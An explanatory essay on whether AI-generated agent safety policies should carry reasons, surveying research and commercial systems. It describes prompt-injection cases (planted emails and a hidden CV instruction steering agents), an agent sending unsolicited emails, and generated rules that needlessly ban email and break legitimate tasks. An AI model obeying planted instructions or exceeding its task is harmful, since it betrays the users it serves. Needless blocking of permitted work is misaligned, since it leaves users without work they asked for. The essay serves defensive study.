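# Should AI-written safety policies come with reasons, and can those reasons be trusted?

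## What is a machine-written safety policy, and what counts as a reason for one?

A machine-written safety policy is a set of rules that a language model writes to limit what an AI agent may do. An AI agent is a language model with access to software tools, so it can search an inbox, edit a file or pay a bill as well as answer questions. Some systems that write these policies also give a one-sentence reason for each rule. Whether to require these reasons, and how far to believe them, is partly a question about computer security and partly a question about what counts as a reason, because a sentence can be a good argument for a rule even if it played no part in producing that rule.

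An agent works in a loop. A control program sends the model the user's request and the history so far, and the model responds with a *tool call*, which gives the name of a tool and its arguments, such as `send_money` with a recipient and an amount. The control program runs the tool, adds the result to the history and asks for the next step, until the model indicates that the task is finished. Each *rule* in a policy allows a tool, forbids it, or sets a condition on its arguments, such as allowing money to go only to Alice. Just before a tool runs, a separate program called the *enforcer* (security engineers call it a reference monitor) checks the proposed call against the rules and blocks it if it breaks one.

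*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's policy from its plan. The plan describes how the agent might complete the task, and the policy defines what it may do along the way. The paper represents a policy as a function π that takes a proposed step and the history so far, and returns 1 if the agent may take the step. A reason is extra text outside this function, and an enforcer can apply the policy without it.

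Developers put the check outside the agent because they cannot rely on the agent. The best-known danger is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text in an email, web page or file to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of recruiting software that asks a model to score a CV containing a hidden instruction to approve the applicant for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the applicant's text as one stream of tokens, with no built-in boundary between them, so David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem. He recommends limiting what the system can do, using safeguards that are not themselves language models. Agents also go wrong without an attacker. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026)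 mention a web-browsing agent that got a "not found" during a search, found the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails.

### Why a model writes the rules

Ordinary software does a fixed job, so somebody can write its permissions once. A phone app's developer picks permissions from a list, and the user accepts them at installation. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, points out that a general-purpose agent has no equivalent of the app developer, and that the right permissions depend on what the user asks it to do.

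Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a tool called `send_money`. An agent needs it when the user asks for a refund to the person who sent money last week, but any use of it would be theft when the user asks only for a summary of the inbox. A rule without conditions must either permit the tool for every task, which leaves the inbox summary open to theft, or forbid it, which prevents the refund. Adding a condition to the rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For example, one of the sample rules that Xiang and colleagues list lets an agent start a transfer only to a verified contact. Under that rule, an agent hijacked while summarizing the inbox could still pay a verified contact, and an honest refund to a stranger would be blocked.

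Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, tested fixed and task-specific policies on the same agent, using twenty file and email tasks and averaging the results over five trials. The agent finished 14.0 tasks with no policy, none under a fixed policy that blocked every change to files or mail, 12.2 under a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, and 12.0 when a language model wrote a new policy for each task. The researchers also planted an email asking for messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded. The permissive fixed policy let the agent forward them even when the user had asked for something else, while the task-specific policies allowed forwarding only when the user had told the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The demonstration is small. The researchers invented the tasks, the restrictive policy was bound to score zero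 because every task required some change, and the security result rests on a single planted message. The results do show the trade-off expected from the `send_money` example.

People could in principle write the task-specific rules themselves. Tsai and Bagdasarian imagine a personal security expert drafting a policy for each situation and call this impractical, which seems right for requests that arrive dozens of times a day. The rules people write themselves can also be too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an announcement about the company's coding agent, reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written their own rule allowing shell commands, and that many of those rules allowed practically anything.

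The other obvious remedy is to ask the user before each action. Anthropic found that users approve 97% of such requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one permission prompt per session with one for a plainly dangerous command, and 13.6% of the testers caught it. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers were not guarding their own projects, but these facts are unlikely to explain so wide a gap. Anthropic's announcement also reported that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, against 3% of single permission requests. The comparison is loose, because people may reject a plan when they want the work done differently and not because they see a danger in it, but it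 suggests that people will examine one document per task more carefully than a long series of prompts.

A *policy generator* is a language model that reads the user's request and writes the rules for that task. Tiffany and colleagues respond to the objection that using one language model to restrain another is circular. They argue that the generator has a narrower job, turning one request into rules, and that it never sees the emails and web pages where an attacker could plant instructions. It reads only *trusted context*, information that the designers assume an attacker cannot alter. In their system, this is the request and the tools' documentation. Tsai and Bagdasarian also include such things as file names and email addresses. A generator that knows the addresses can restrict email to one team instead of the whole company, but they note that somebody could hide an instruction in the text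 of an address.

A policy generator can make mistakes even when attackers can't reach it. Tiffany and colleagues concede that a vague request produces a broad policy. For some tasks, no policy written in advance will work. Xiang and colleagues give the example of debugging, where nobody can know at the start which files the agent will have to open, so the rules have to change along the way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also lists an unsolved problem: verifying that a generated policy captures what the user meant. Someone who wants to check has to compare a request in English with a rule in something close to code, and a reason, if the system supplies one, is meant to connect the two.

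### Reasons for rules and reasons for decisions

A policy generator's *stated reason* is the text it attaches to a rule as justification. Several papers call this a rationale.

One kind of reason explains a particular decision. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) argued that it is important to distinguish justifying a practice from justifying a particular action that falls under it, and the same distinction applies here. Suppose the enforcer blocks an email to a stranger because a rule allows email only to colleagues. If the enforcer is an ordinary program, that explanation of the decision is complete, and anyone can confirm it by running the check again. Rerunning the check doesn't explain why the policy contains the rule, however. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts it as an advantage of explicit policies that people can explain each decision by pointing to a rule. This is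 an advantage, but the explanation stops at the rule. Doubt about the language model's reasons now applies to the policy instead of to each decision, which is an improvement because there are far fewer rules than decisions.

Some systems work differently. Anthropic's automated check runs each action through a classifier, so apart from the standing permission rules set by users and administrators, nobody can read a policy for the task beforehand, and any explanation can only be of a single verdict. Xiang and colleagues also allow for enforcers that call a language model, and when they do, the reason for a single decision becomes uncertain again.

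The other related concept is the *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers introduced it mainly to improve models' performance, whereas an ordinary explanation is meant for a reader. Sun also classifies explanations by whether the model generates them before or after the answer. An explanation generated afterwards cannot have influenced the answer. When the explanation comes first, as in a chain of thought, the model generates the answer from both the input and the explanation, so the explanation may have influenced the answer, though this is not guaranteed.

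A policy generator writes a rule, *y*, and a stated reason for it, *z*, and may write them in either order. A reason written second is an *after-the-fact reason*, which lawyers call a post hoc rationalization. It can still be accurate, just as a person can accurately explain today a decision they made yesterday. The order determines only whether the text of the reason could have influenced the rule.

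### Four ways to judge a stated reason

In an invented example, a user asks an agent that books meeting rooms to reserve a room for eight people for Thursday's design review, from two to three o'clock. The policy generator writes three rules.

| Rule | Stated reason |
|---|---|
| `book_room`: the room number must begin with 3 | The agent may book only third-floor rooms, because they come first in the building directory. |
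| `book_room`: the length must be at most 600 minutes | The review lasts one hour, and a longer booking would keep other teams out of the room. |
| `cancel_booking`: never allowed | The task is to make one booking, so the agent has no need to cancel any. |

*Fit* is whether a rule allows and forbids what its stated reason describes. *Adequacy* is whether that reason, if true, justifies the rule. The third-floor rule fits its reason exactly, and the reason may be true, but it is inadequate because the order of a directory doesn't justify closing off the rest of the building. If every room on the third floor seats six, the agent cannot do its job.

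The time limit has the opposite problem. Its reason is good, since a one-hour meeting shouldn't block a room all day, but the limit is set at 600 minutes, which is ten hours. The generator presumably meant 60. A user who reads the reason and skims the number will approve a rule that still lets the agent block a room all day.

The ban on cancelling passes both tests. It forbids what the reason implies it should forbid, and a task that needs no cancellations is a good ground for allowing none. But suppose the generator's instructions include example policies to imitate, as Tsai and Bagdasarian's do, and in this invented case every example forbids any tool that deletes things. The generator copied that pattern, and it would have written the same ban if the user had asked it to move the review to a bigger room, which requires cancelling the old booking. The stated reason then fails on *faithfulness*,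 which is whether a stated reason is what actually led the model to its choice. A *counterfactual test* changes the request to see whether the rule changes as the reason implies.

Today's ban on cancellations does no harm, whether or not the reason given for it is faithful. An unfaithful reason causes a problem later, when a user who believed it expects the generator to permit cancellations once a task calls for them. The silly reason about the directory could well be faithful, and if so, it is useful because it shows someone what to repair.

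Philosophers make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. Its example is a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in its favour. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce it to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, but the reduction in obesity would support the tax just as well. If she cited obesity in public, her stated reason would be adequate because it supports the tax, but unfaithful because it was not why she acted.

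A language model may not have motives. But the Encyclopedia also recognises reasons that explain an action without favouring it or having motivated anyone, and the influence of the model policies would be one of those. A stated reason is faithful if it correctly reports what made the difference to the output, and that report can be right or wrong whether or not the model deliberated.

Reasons also differ in *plausibility*, or how convincing they sound to a reader. The reasons given for the time limit and the ban on cancelling both sound fine, but the time limit is wrong and the reason given for the ban is not the real one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing plausibility with faithfulness. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's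 actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

A careful person who has the rule, the reason and some knowledge of the office can assess fit and adequacy by reasoning alone, but assessing faithfulness takes experiments on the model. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies, so a perfectly faithful one will probably never be found, and that we should ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its use.

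### Who reads the reason

How a reason is used depends on who reads it. In Tsai and Bagdasarian's design, a user may see the rules and their reasons and approve the policy before the agent starts. Afterwards, the user, the developer or a trusted third party may audit the logged policies. When the enforcer blocks a call, the agent receives the stated reason so that it can try something more suitable. Tiffany and colleagues go further and show the agent the whole policy, with the generator's rationale, from the start.

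The person who approves a policy has only that policy to decide on and little time. Fit and adequacy matter most here, because a rule that is right for the current task will work however it was produced. Approvers are also the readers most likely to be misled by a plausible reason, since they may read it and skip the code beside it. An auditor usually has broader questions about why a bad rule got through and whether the generator will write another like it. An unfaithful reason leads the auditor to fix the wrong thing.

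Faithfulness hardly matters for the agent, which needs to be told what it may do, but a mismatch between rule and reason can still affect its behavior. If the rule permits a ten-hour booking and the reason says the review lasts one hour, an agent that is working properly will probably book one hour, while an agent under an attacker's control can book all ten because the enforcer checks only the number.

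## Which AI systems write safety rules, and do they say why?

Of five research systems and two commercial ones that use a language model to write or apply an agent's safety rules, only Conseca and Sapien, both built largely at Google, give reasons for the rules themselves. Several systems explain why they blocked a particular tool call, which is easier because the explanation can just cite a rule.

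### Reasons written alongside the rules

Conseca is the system used in Tsai and Bagdasarian's twenty-task trial. Its policy generator reads each request along with the documentation for the agent's tools, the trusted context and a few example policies. In the prototype, the trusted context included the user's name, the date, file names and email addresses, but not the contents of any file or email.

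For each tool, the generator writes a yes or no on whether the agent may use it at all, a condition on the tool's arguments, and a sentence explaining both. The prototype expresses the conditions as text patterns. In the paper's example, a user called Alice asks the agent to get her unread work emails and respond to any that are urgent. The generator allows `send_email` if the sender is Alice, the recipient has a work address and the subject contains "urgent". It forbids `delete_email` outright, with the reason "We are not deleting any emails in this task."

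The reason for the `send_email` rule begins with a justification: the task calls for urgent responses. The rest restates the three conditions in English. This helps readers who can't decipher text patterns (though the published patterns don't quite match the English), but it doesn't justify the conditions. For example, it doesn't explain why a reply to an urgent message must have the word "urgent" in its subject line.

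The reason is also the last field, so a model that fills in the fields in order has already written the rule when it starts on the reason. By the definition given earlier, that makes it an after-the-fact reason, even though it comes immediately after the rule.

Conseca makes user approval and later audits optional, but it always includes the reason for a blocked command in the agent's next prompt. The agent can fail up to ten times before it gives up. Tsai and Bagdasarian leave it to experts, "perhaps automated", to ensure that the reasons match the rules.

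Their trial tested none of these human uses. It measured how many tasks the agent finished and whether it forwarded emails when it shouldn't. The agent ran on an old model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and finished 12.0 of twenty tasks with Conseca's policies and 14.0 with no policy. Even without a policy, four tasks failed because they needed more than a hundred commands, and two more were too complex for the agent. With Conseca's policies, it finished slightly fewer because they blocked steps that a task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty summary file before writing to it, and the agent couldn't find another way to do the task. A current model probably could, so these early figures are a poor guide to how many tasks such policies would prevent an agent from finishing today.

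Conseca judges each tool call separately, which limits what its rules can express. In the refund example, the right recipient and amount are in the transaction history, which the agent hasn't read when the generator writes the policy. Tiffany and colleagues designed Sapien to handle such cases. A Sapien policy describes permitted sequences of calls, and it can store the result of one call and use it to check another. For the refund, the agent must first list the transactions, and may then send money only to someone in the past week's list, and only in an amount that also appears there.

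These policies are harder to read than Conseca's because they combine a formal expression with short Python functions, so an English explanation is more useful. Sapien's generator does write one. In the first of two calls, the model drafts a rationale and a policy. In the second, it reviews the draft against a checklist, with items such as valid syntax and whether the agent has the read-only tools it needs, and then produces the final policy and code.

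The paper's wording suggests that the model writes the rationale before the policy. If so, the rationale could have influenced the rules, which is an advantage over Conseca's order. But the second call may change the rules, and the paper doesn't mention revising the rationale to match, so the rationale could explain a draft that differs from the final policy. This would matter little to the agent, since Sapien also shows it the policy, but a person who relied on the rationale could miss a changed rule. Tiffany and colleagues think the policies can give strong protection without human audit, so they don't count on a person reading the rationale.

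There is much better evidence for Sapien's policies than for Conseca's. AgentDojo is a benchmark of 97 short tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, along with attacks on them. Across four models, the agent finished one to five fewer of these tasks under Sapien than with no policy. On Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks across 32 applications, its success rate stayed within 4% of the unrestricted agent's. Tiffany and colleagues ran all of Toolathlon with only one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. On a sample of twenty tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it.

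To test security, the researchers assumed that an attacker had already taken control of the agent, then checked whether the policy would permit any sequence of calls that achieved the attacker's goal. Sapien ruled out 93.2% to 95.2% of 949 attacks on AgentDojo, depending on the model. A plain list of permitted tools, also written by a model for each task, ruled out 82.7% to 86.8%. On the full Toolathlon set, Sapien ruled out 64.6% of attacks and the list ruled out 32.4%. On the smaller sample, Sapien's results ranged from 62.5% to 85.0%. Toolathlon was harder because the researchers wrote attacks that misuse the tools and data each task needs. On both benchmarks, more than four-fifths of the attacks that remained possible depended on meaning, such as the contents of a message, which can't be checked with exact conditions.

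None of this isolates the effect of the rationale, since the researchers didn't test Sapien without it. They report one failure of the plain tool list, which they modelled on Conseca. A user asked the agent to carry out a to-do list received by email. The generator forbade `send_email` on the grounds that "The user did not request sending any emails" and that allowing it would risk a data leak. The task failed because the to-do list required a reply.

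That reason is inadequate because the user had left the details of the job to an email that the generator couldn't see. Many people would still have approved it, since it fits the rule and sounds responsible. A reader could have caught the mistake by asking what the to-do list might contain, but nothing in the reason prompts that question.

Sapien handled the same task by leaving a gap in the policy and filling it once the agent had fetched the list. The completed policy allowed an email only to the person who had sent the list. But to fill such a gap, the generator has to read text from outside the trusted context. An attacker who wrote that text may influence the new rules and any reasons given for them.

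### Rules that change during the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, accept this danger and try to contain it. Their system lets a model propose a new policy after any tool call, and a separate program compares the proposal with the old policy. The program is an SMT solver, which determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. If the proposal allows no tool calls that the old policy didn't, it is a *narrowing* and takes effect immediately. If it allows even one new call, it is an *expansion* and needs approval.

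In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to do what an email from Alice says. The initial policy allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to summarize recent messages and post the summary on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the model proposes adding three tools. This expands the policy, so it needs approval. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is `alice`, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. This narrows the policy, so it goes through without approval. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this leads the model to propose `send_email`, the solver classifies the change as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

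Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy generator. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark of planted instructions, the figures were 70.3% and 3.9%. The researchers approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so human judgement didn't contribute to the results. Most of the protection came from the initial policy, which alone cut the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. These attack rates can't be compared directly with Sapien's, because the agent in Progent's tests could resist an attack by itself, whereas Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the agent had already been compromised.

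Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so a human approver would have little to do. With manual approval, the attack rate fell to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed an approver with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to just anyone and would reject any malicious address. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, by contrast, most testers missed a plainly dangerous command. Asking people less often should help, but the zero is better read as what an ideal approver could achieve.

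Progent gives this approver very little explanation. In the prompts they publish, which are shortened, Shi and colleagues ask the model for restrictions on each tool and later for an updated policy, but not for reasons. After a blocked call, the agent does receive a message containing the word "reason". That message might show how the call's arguments broke the rule's conditions, but it doesn't explain why the rule exists.

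An approver who sees a request for `send_email` halfway through a task would want to know why the agent needs it. In the example, the legitimate request for Slack and the malicious request for email both come from something the agent has just read. But a reason is least trustworthy at this point, because the model writing it has read the same text, and a planted instruction could include its own justification. An approver would be safer with a link to the passage that prompted the request, which shows whether it came from Alice's email or a stranger's.

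### What the commercial systems return

Amazon and Google both start with a rule written by a person. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, uses a model to translate the rule into Cedar, a formal language for permissions. *Writing policies in natural language*, a guide from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives the example of a sentence allowing the user "refund-agent" to process refunds of less than $500. The Cedar version permits the refund tool when the caller has that username and the amount is below 500. AWS now has customers write policies in Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also depend on what happened earlier in a session.

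The guide warns against vague wording. It rejects a rule that allows transfers "when the amount is reasonable" and recommends a limit of $10,000. This is sound advice for anyone who wants a rule that a program can enforce, but the number loses the hint of purpose that "reasonable" gave. The model receives a sentence in which the author has already turned the purpose into a figure, and whether $10,000 was a legal threshold or a guess can't be determined from it.

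According to AWS's *PolicyGeneration*, a reviewer gets one or more candidate policies, each with findings such as validation results, possible problems and recommendations. PolicyLayer's *policy_generation_list_assets*, an outside vendor's description of the tool, lists findings for a policy that allows everything and for a sentence that the model couldn't translate. The reviewer also gets the original English beside the Cedar, according to the same page. AWS documents no field for giving reasons. A policy can include a free-text description, but according to AWS's *class Policy (construct)*, it is optional and empty by default.

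This may be enough for a simple rule, because the reviewer can compare a sentence with a few lines of code, and the automatic checks catch some of the worst mistakes. It is less satisfactory when the model offers several policies to choose from. AWS's *ListPolicyGenerationAssets* describes these candidates as different options or variations produced from the same input. AWS's guide gives "Allow when A or B and C" as an example of an unclear rule, since it could mean "(A or B) and C" or "A or (B and C)". If the model returned one policy for each reading, the reviewer could learn the difference from a single sentence beside each. Without those sentences, the reviewer has to work out the difference from the code, which the translation was supposed to make unnecessary.

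Google Cloud's semantic governance service avoids the translation problem by applying rules in the ordinary English an administrator writes, such as a ban on automated refunds above $75. Each time the agent proposes a tool call, a language model reads the call, the user's prompt, the conversation so far and the rules, and then allows or denies the call. Unless the administrator turns the feature off, the model also checks whether the call matches what the user asked for. It should therefore block an email when the user asked for a calendar summary, even if no rule mentions email.

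Each denial includes a readable reason, which Google sends to the agent so that it can explain the block to the user. This is useful to a customer who wants to know why an $89 refund failed. It is less useful to a security investigator, because the documentation describes no reason for calls that the model allows. When an attack succeeds, the model has allowed a call it should have denied, and the investigator would want to know why.

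This gap is more serious for the check against the user's request, because that check has no written rule that anyone could review in advance. After a denial, the model's reason is the only account of the standard it applied. With the refund limit, a reader can at least compare the reason with the sentence the administrator wrote.

*Govern your agents* suggests running some of Google Cloud's other controls, those on access, in an audit mode first, which produces a report of the calls they would have blocked. The report doesn't explain why a rule exists, but reviewers can use it to find rules that would block legitimate work, a problem that a well-written reason could easily hide.

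### Rules written after something goes wrong

Two research systems write new rules based on past failures. Neither system's rules include reasons, although having a failure to cite should make reasons easier to supply.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) describes a system that responds after an agent has caused harm. In one example, an agent preparing a report on a computer's configuration copies a sensitive system file into an unprotected folder. AIR detects the copy, has the agent delete it and ends the task. A model then reads the agent's plan, the tool call, the state of the computer and the condition that identified the incident, and writes a rule to stop it from happening again. The rule blocks any plan to copy files from system directories into users' folders. AIR adds it automatically and applies it to later tasks.

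The rule contains the tool that triggers it, the condition to check and an order to block. It has no field for a reason and no reference to the incident. An administrator who finds the rule six months later, while trying to make a backup, can't tell whether it followed a serious leak or a harmless test. AIR had that information when the model wrote the rule and could easily have stored it. A record of the incident would also be more reliable than a model's explanation, because the administrator could check what happened without trusting the model's account of its choice.

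The rules seem to work. Xiao and colleagues ran the same sample of risky tasks three times, letting AIR add or refine rules as it went. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to none for an agent that writes code, and from 67 to 5 and then 2 for an agent acting in a simulated home. Because the tasks stayed the same, this is mainly evidence that AIR prevents repeat incidents, and weaker evidence that it prevents new ones. AIR also flagged none of 85 harmless tasks as incidents, but that test did not measure whether its rules block harmless plans.

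In a separate experiment, Xiao and colleagues had GPT-5 write the rules for detecting and repairing incidents, which they had first written by hand. Some of its rules were too specific, such as one about putting a metal fork in a microwave, which misses other dangerous objects. Others were so general that they would cause false alarms. The researchers concluded that people need to validate and correct such rules. A stated purpose would help them correct the fork rule. If they knew the aim was to keep metal out of microwaves, they could see that the rule should also cover spoons.

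*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model drafts rules from the tools' specifications, records of successful tasks and records of attacks that got through. A solver then searches for any situation in which the draft would violate safety requirements fixed in advance. If the solver finds one, the model revises the rules. Administrators confirm the rules before they take effect, and the system applies the same rules to every later task.

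The researchers request "auditable" rules in their prompts, but the rule format has no field for a reason. It consists of an identifier, a layer, an effect such as "deny", a condition and its executable form. The identifiers are long enough to give some idea of what each rule does. For instance, a rule whose identifier ends in "BALANCE-READ-NOT-REQUIRED" stops an agent from reading a bank balance before it pays a bill, unless the task calls for a balance check. An administrator might wonder why, since checking the balance before paying seems prudent. The rule may be a response to an attack that used the balance, or it may reflect a quirk of the training tasks, but readers can't tell which from the published catalogue of rules.

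The question matters in practice because ActGov's rules transfer poorly to new settings. On AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require an agent to follow instructions from third parties, an agent using DeepSeek-v4-pro finished 76.7% of tasks without any defence. It finished 60.0% under rules developed on other AgentDyn cases, but only 10.0% under rules developed on AgentDojo. No attack succeeded in that last test, but blocking attacks is easier when the rules also block most of the work. An organisation that wanted to adapt the rules would need to know which of them guard against a general danger and which depend on the old setting, and accurate reasons could provide that information.

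Zhang and colleagues also tested Progent, with mixed results. With the same model, the agent under Progent finished 81.6% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 87.8% undefended, but only 21.7% of AgentDyn tasks. The comparison favours ActGov, whose rules were developed on the same benchmark through ten rounds of refinement and human review. Even so, the gap suggests that rules written during a task can become far too strict when much of the legitimate work depends on what the agent discovers as it works.

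None of the seven systems requires a person to check the stated reason before a rule takes effect. Any required check applies to the rule itself.

| System | Who writes the rule | When | Is there a reason? | Who reads it | What checks the rule or reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | Model | Before each task | Yes, for each rule | Agent; optionally user or auditor | Experts, "perhaps automated", compare the two |
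| Sapien | Model | Before each task, with gaps filled later | Yes, with the draft policy | Agent | A second model call checks the draft policy |
| Progent | Model | Before and during each task | Only for blocked calls | Agent | A solver classifies updates; expansions need approval |
| Amazon AgentCore | Person, with a model translating | Before deployment | No; findings instead | No reader | Automatic validation, then a person's choice |
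| Google semantic governance | Person | Before deployment | Only for blocked calls | Agent, which can tell the user | No check on the model's verdict described |
| AIR | Model | After an incident | No | No reader | No check before the new rule takes effect |
| ActGov | Model | Before deployment, using past failures | No | No reader | A solver, then an administrator |

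## Should a machine that writes safety rules have to justify them?

People who write rules for a government usually have to give reasons for them. In the United States, section 553 of the *Administrative Procedure Act* requires a federal agency that proposes a rule to publish a notice, invite comments and consider them. Final rules must then include "a concise general statement of their basis and purpose". In the European Union, Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, under *Part Six Institutional and Financial Provisions*, requires legal acts to state the reasons behind them and refer to any proposals or opinions that the treaties require.

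Neither law covers a policy generator, but they show that a duty to justify rules might require a purpose and a basis for each rule. The purpose is what the rule-maker wants the rule to achieve, and the basis is what led the rule-maker to think it would work. In the invented room-booking example, the time limit's purpose is to stop the agent from blocking a room that other teams need. Its basis is the user's statement that the review runs from two to three o'clock. Conseca's reason for forbidding deletion, that the task involves no deleting, gives only a basis. The reader has to infer the purpose, which is presumably to stop a hijacked agent from destroying the user's mail.

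The American duty has exceptions. Section 553 doesn't apply to rules about military or foreign affairs, an agency's own staff, or grants, benefits and contracts. An agency can also skip the notice and comments if it has good cause for finding them impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest, but it must include that finding in the rule, with brief reasons.

The law on when new rules take effect would be a bad model for AI agents. A new rule must normally wait thirty days, but a rule that lifts a restriction can take effect at once. This makes sense for citizens, who need time to prepare for new restrictions but not for their removal. For an agent, lifting a restriction is usually more dangerous than adding one. A new restriction may make a task fail, but a new permission may let a hijacked agent send money to a stranger. Progent reverses the legal preference by immediately applying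 changes that narrow an agent's permissions and holding changes that expand them for approval.

### Explaining a decision instead of a rule

Much of the debate about explaining AI concerns a different duty, the duty to explain a single decision to the person it affects. The leading European case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her a poor risk. When she asked why, the agency said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", but the score it disclosed showed that she had very good credit. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was false, and it asked the EU's highest court what the agency had to tell her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

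The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that a customer whose credit had been assessed automatically had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. This right exists mainly to let people contest automated decisions, which they can't do effectively without understanding them. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, because most people couldn't follow either. The court's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result.

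The word "actually" makes this a demand for faithfulness. If a company gave a sensible reason for refusing credit but had refused for a different reason, its explanation would not meet the demand. Someone can also test an explanation that describes how different data would have changed the result.

But someone has to be able to test it. The Vienna court worried that the right would be worthless if customers couldn't check what companies told them, since any company could then supply incorrect information. Its expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the customer's values and a list of scores that the same calculation produced in the six months before and after hers. The EU judges ruled that a company that objects that such material contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A similar arrangement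 could work for policy generators, whose instructions a vendor may not want to publish.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* gives people a newer right to an explanation. When an organisation makes a decision using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, a person affected can ask it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person, and they consider those effects harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

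The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and this right appears to have applied since then. Shortly before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the sections containing the main rules for the relevant high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Article 86, which contains the right, is outside those sections and was not amended. The right may have little effect yet, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already on the market when those sections start to apply, unless their designs later change significantly. Public authorities have until August 2030 to bring the systems they use into line.

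Few agent policies will trigger either right. A ban on deleting emails rarely has a legal effect on anyone, although a policy that determined who got a loan might. Under either right, a customer can also learn that a $75 cap blocked a refund without learning why the cap exists, a reason that the duties on rule-makers do cover. People ask for explanations of decisions they dislike, but when a rule is too loose, it allows the agent's action and there is no refusal to ask about.

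### What reasons do for human decision-makers

If reasons are worth requiring from a policy generator, they should serve some of the purposes they serve when people give them. According to the legal scholarship reviewed in *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023), giving reasons improves decisions, helps people challenge them, shows respect for the people involved and strengthens the decision-maker's authority. The paper concludes that explanations of AI systems only strengthen authority, and that this effect is dangerous.

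Having to give reasons disciplines a decision-maker. An official who has to justify a decision takes more time over it, and may drop an option that would be embarrassing to defend. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues point out that concern for colleagues' opinions doesn't influence an algorithm. They also note that the prediction systems they studied don't use the explanations, which a separate method typically produces after the prediction.

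This is right about those systems and about a policy generator that writes its reason last. But a reason that the model writes first can change the rule, and this doesn't require the model to fear embarrassment. Experiments would have to show whether the change improves the rule, and neither Conseca's trial nor Sapien's compared rules written with and without reasons.

Researchers could easily run the experiment by having the same model write policies for the same AgentDojo tasks with a reason before each rule, after it, or not at all, and counting the tasks completed and the attacks ruled out. They would also need a version in which the model first writes an equal amount of other text, since extra text before an answer can improve the answer even if the text isn't a justification. Many current models already write a long chain of thought before they answer, so a required reason may add little.

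Requiring a machine to justify its rules might even make them worse. In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) generally favour explanations and recommend holding AI systems to about the same standard as people. But they warn that someone who has to explain a decision may reject the best option for one that is easier to defend. For a policy generator, that will often be a ban. The ban on email that ruined the to-do-list task in the Sapien trial may be an example, since it is easier to sound responsible when forbidding email than when allowing it, though the generator might have written the ban without having to give a reason.

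Reasons also let other people review a decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that explanations of AI can do this, because the usual methods produce a rough approximation of the model, often as a chart of which inputs mattered most. Experts can use such a chart as a clue, but most people can't read it. This objection is much weaker for a policy generator, because its reason is an English sentence that a reviewer can compare with the rule without knowing how the model works internally.

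They also question whether the explanation is honest. Lenders and borrowers want different things, so a lender may have reason to give an ambiguous explanation. The user of a personal agent and the company that supplies it mostly want the same rules, but a shop whose agent handles complaints may not want customers to learn why it refuses refunds. A reviewer can still check the fit and adequacy of the shop's reasons, but checking their faithfulness is harder.

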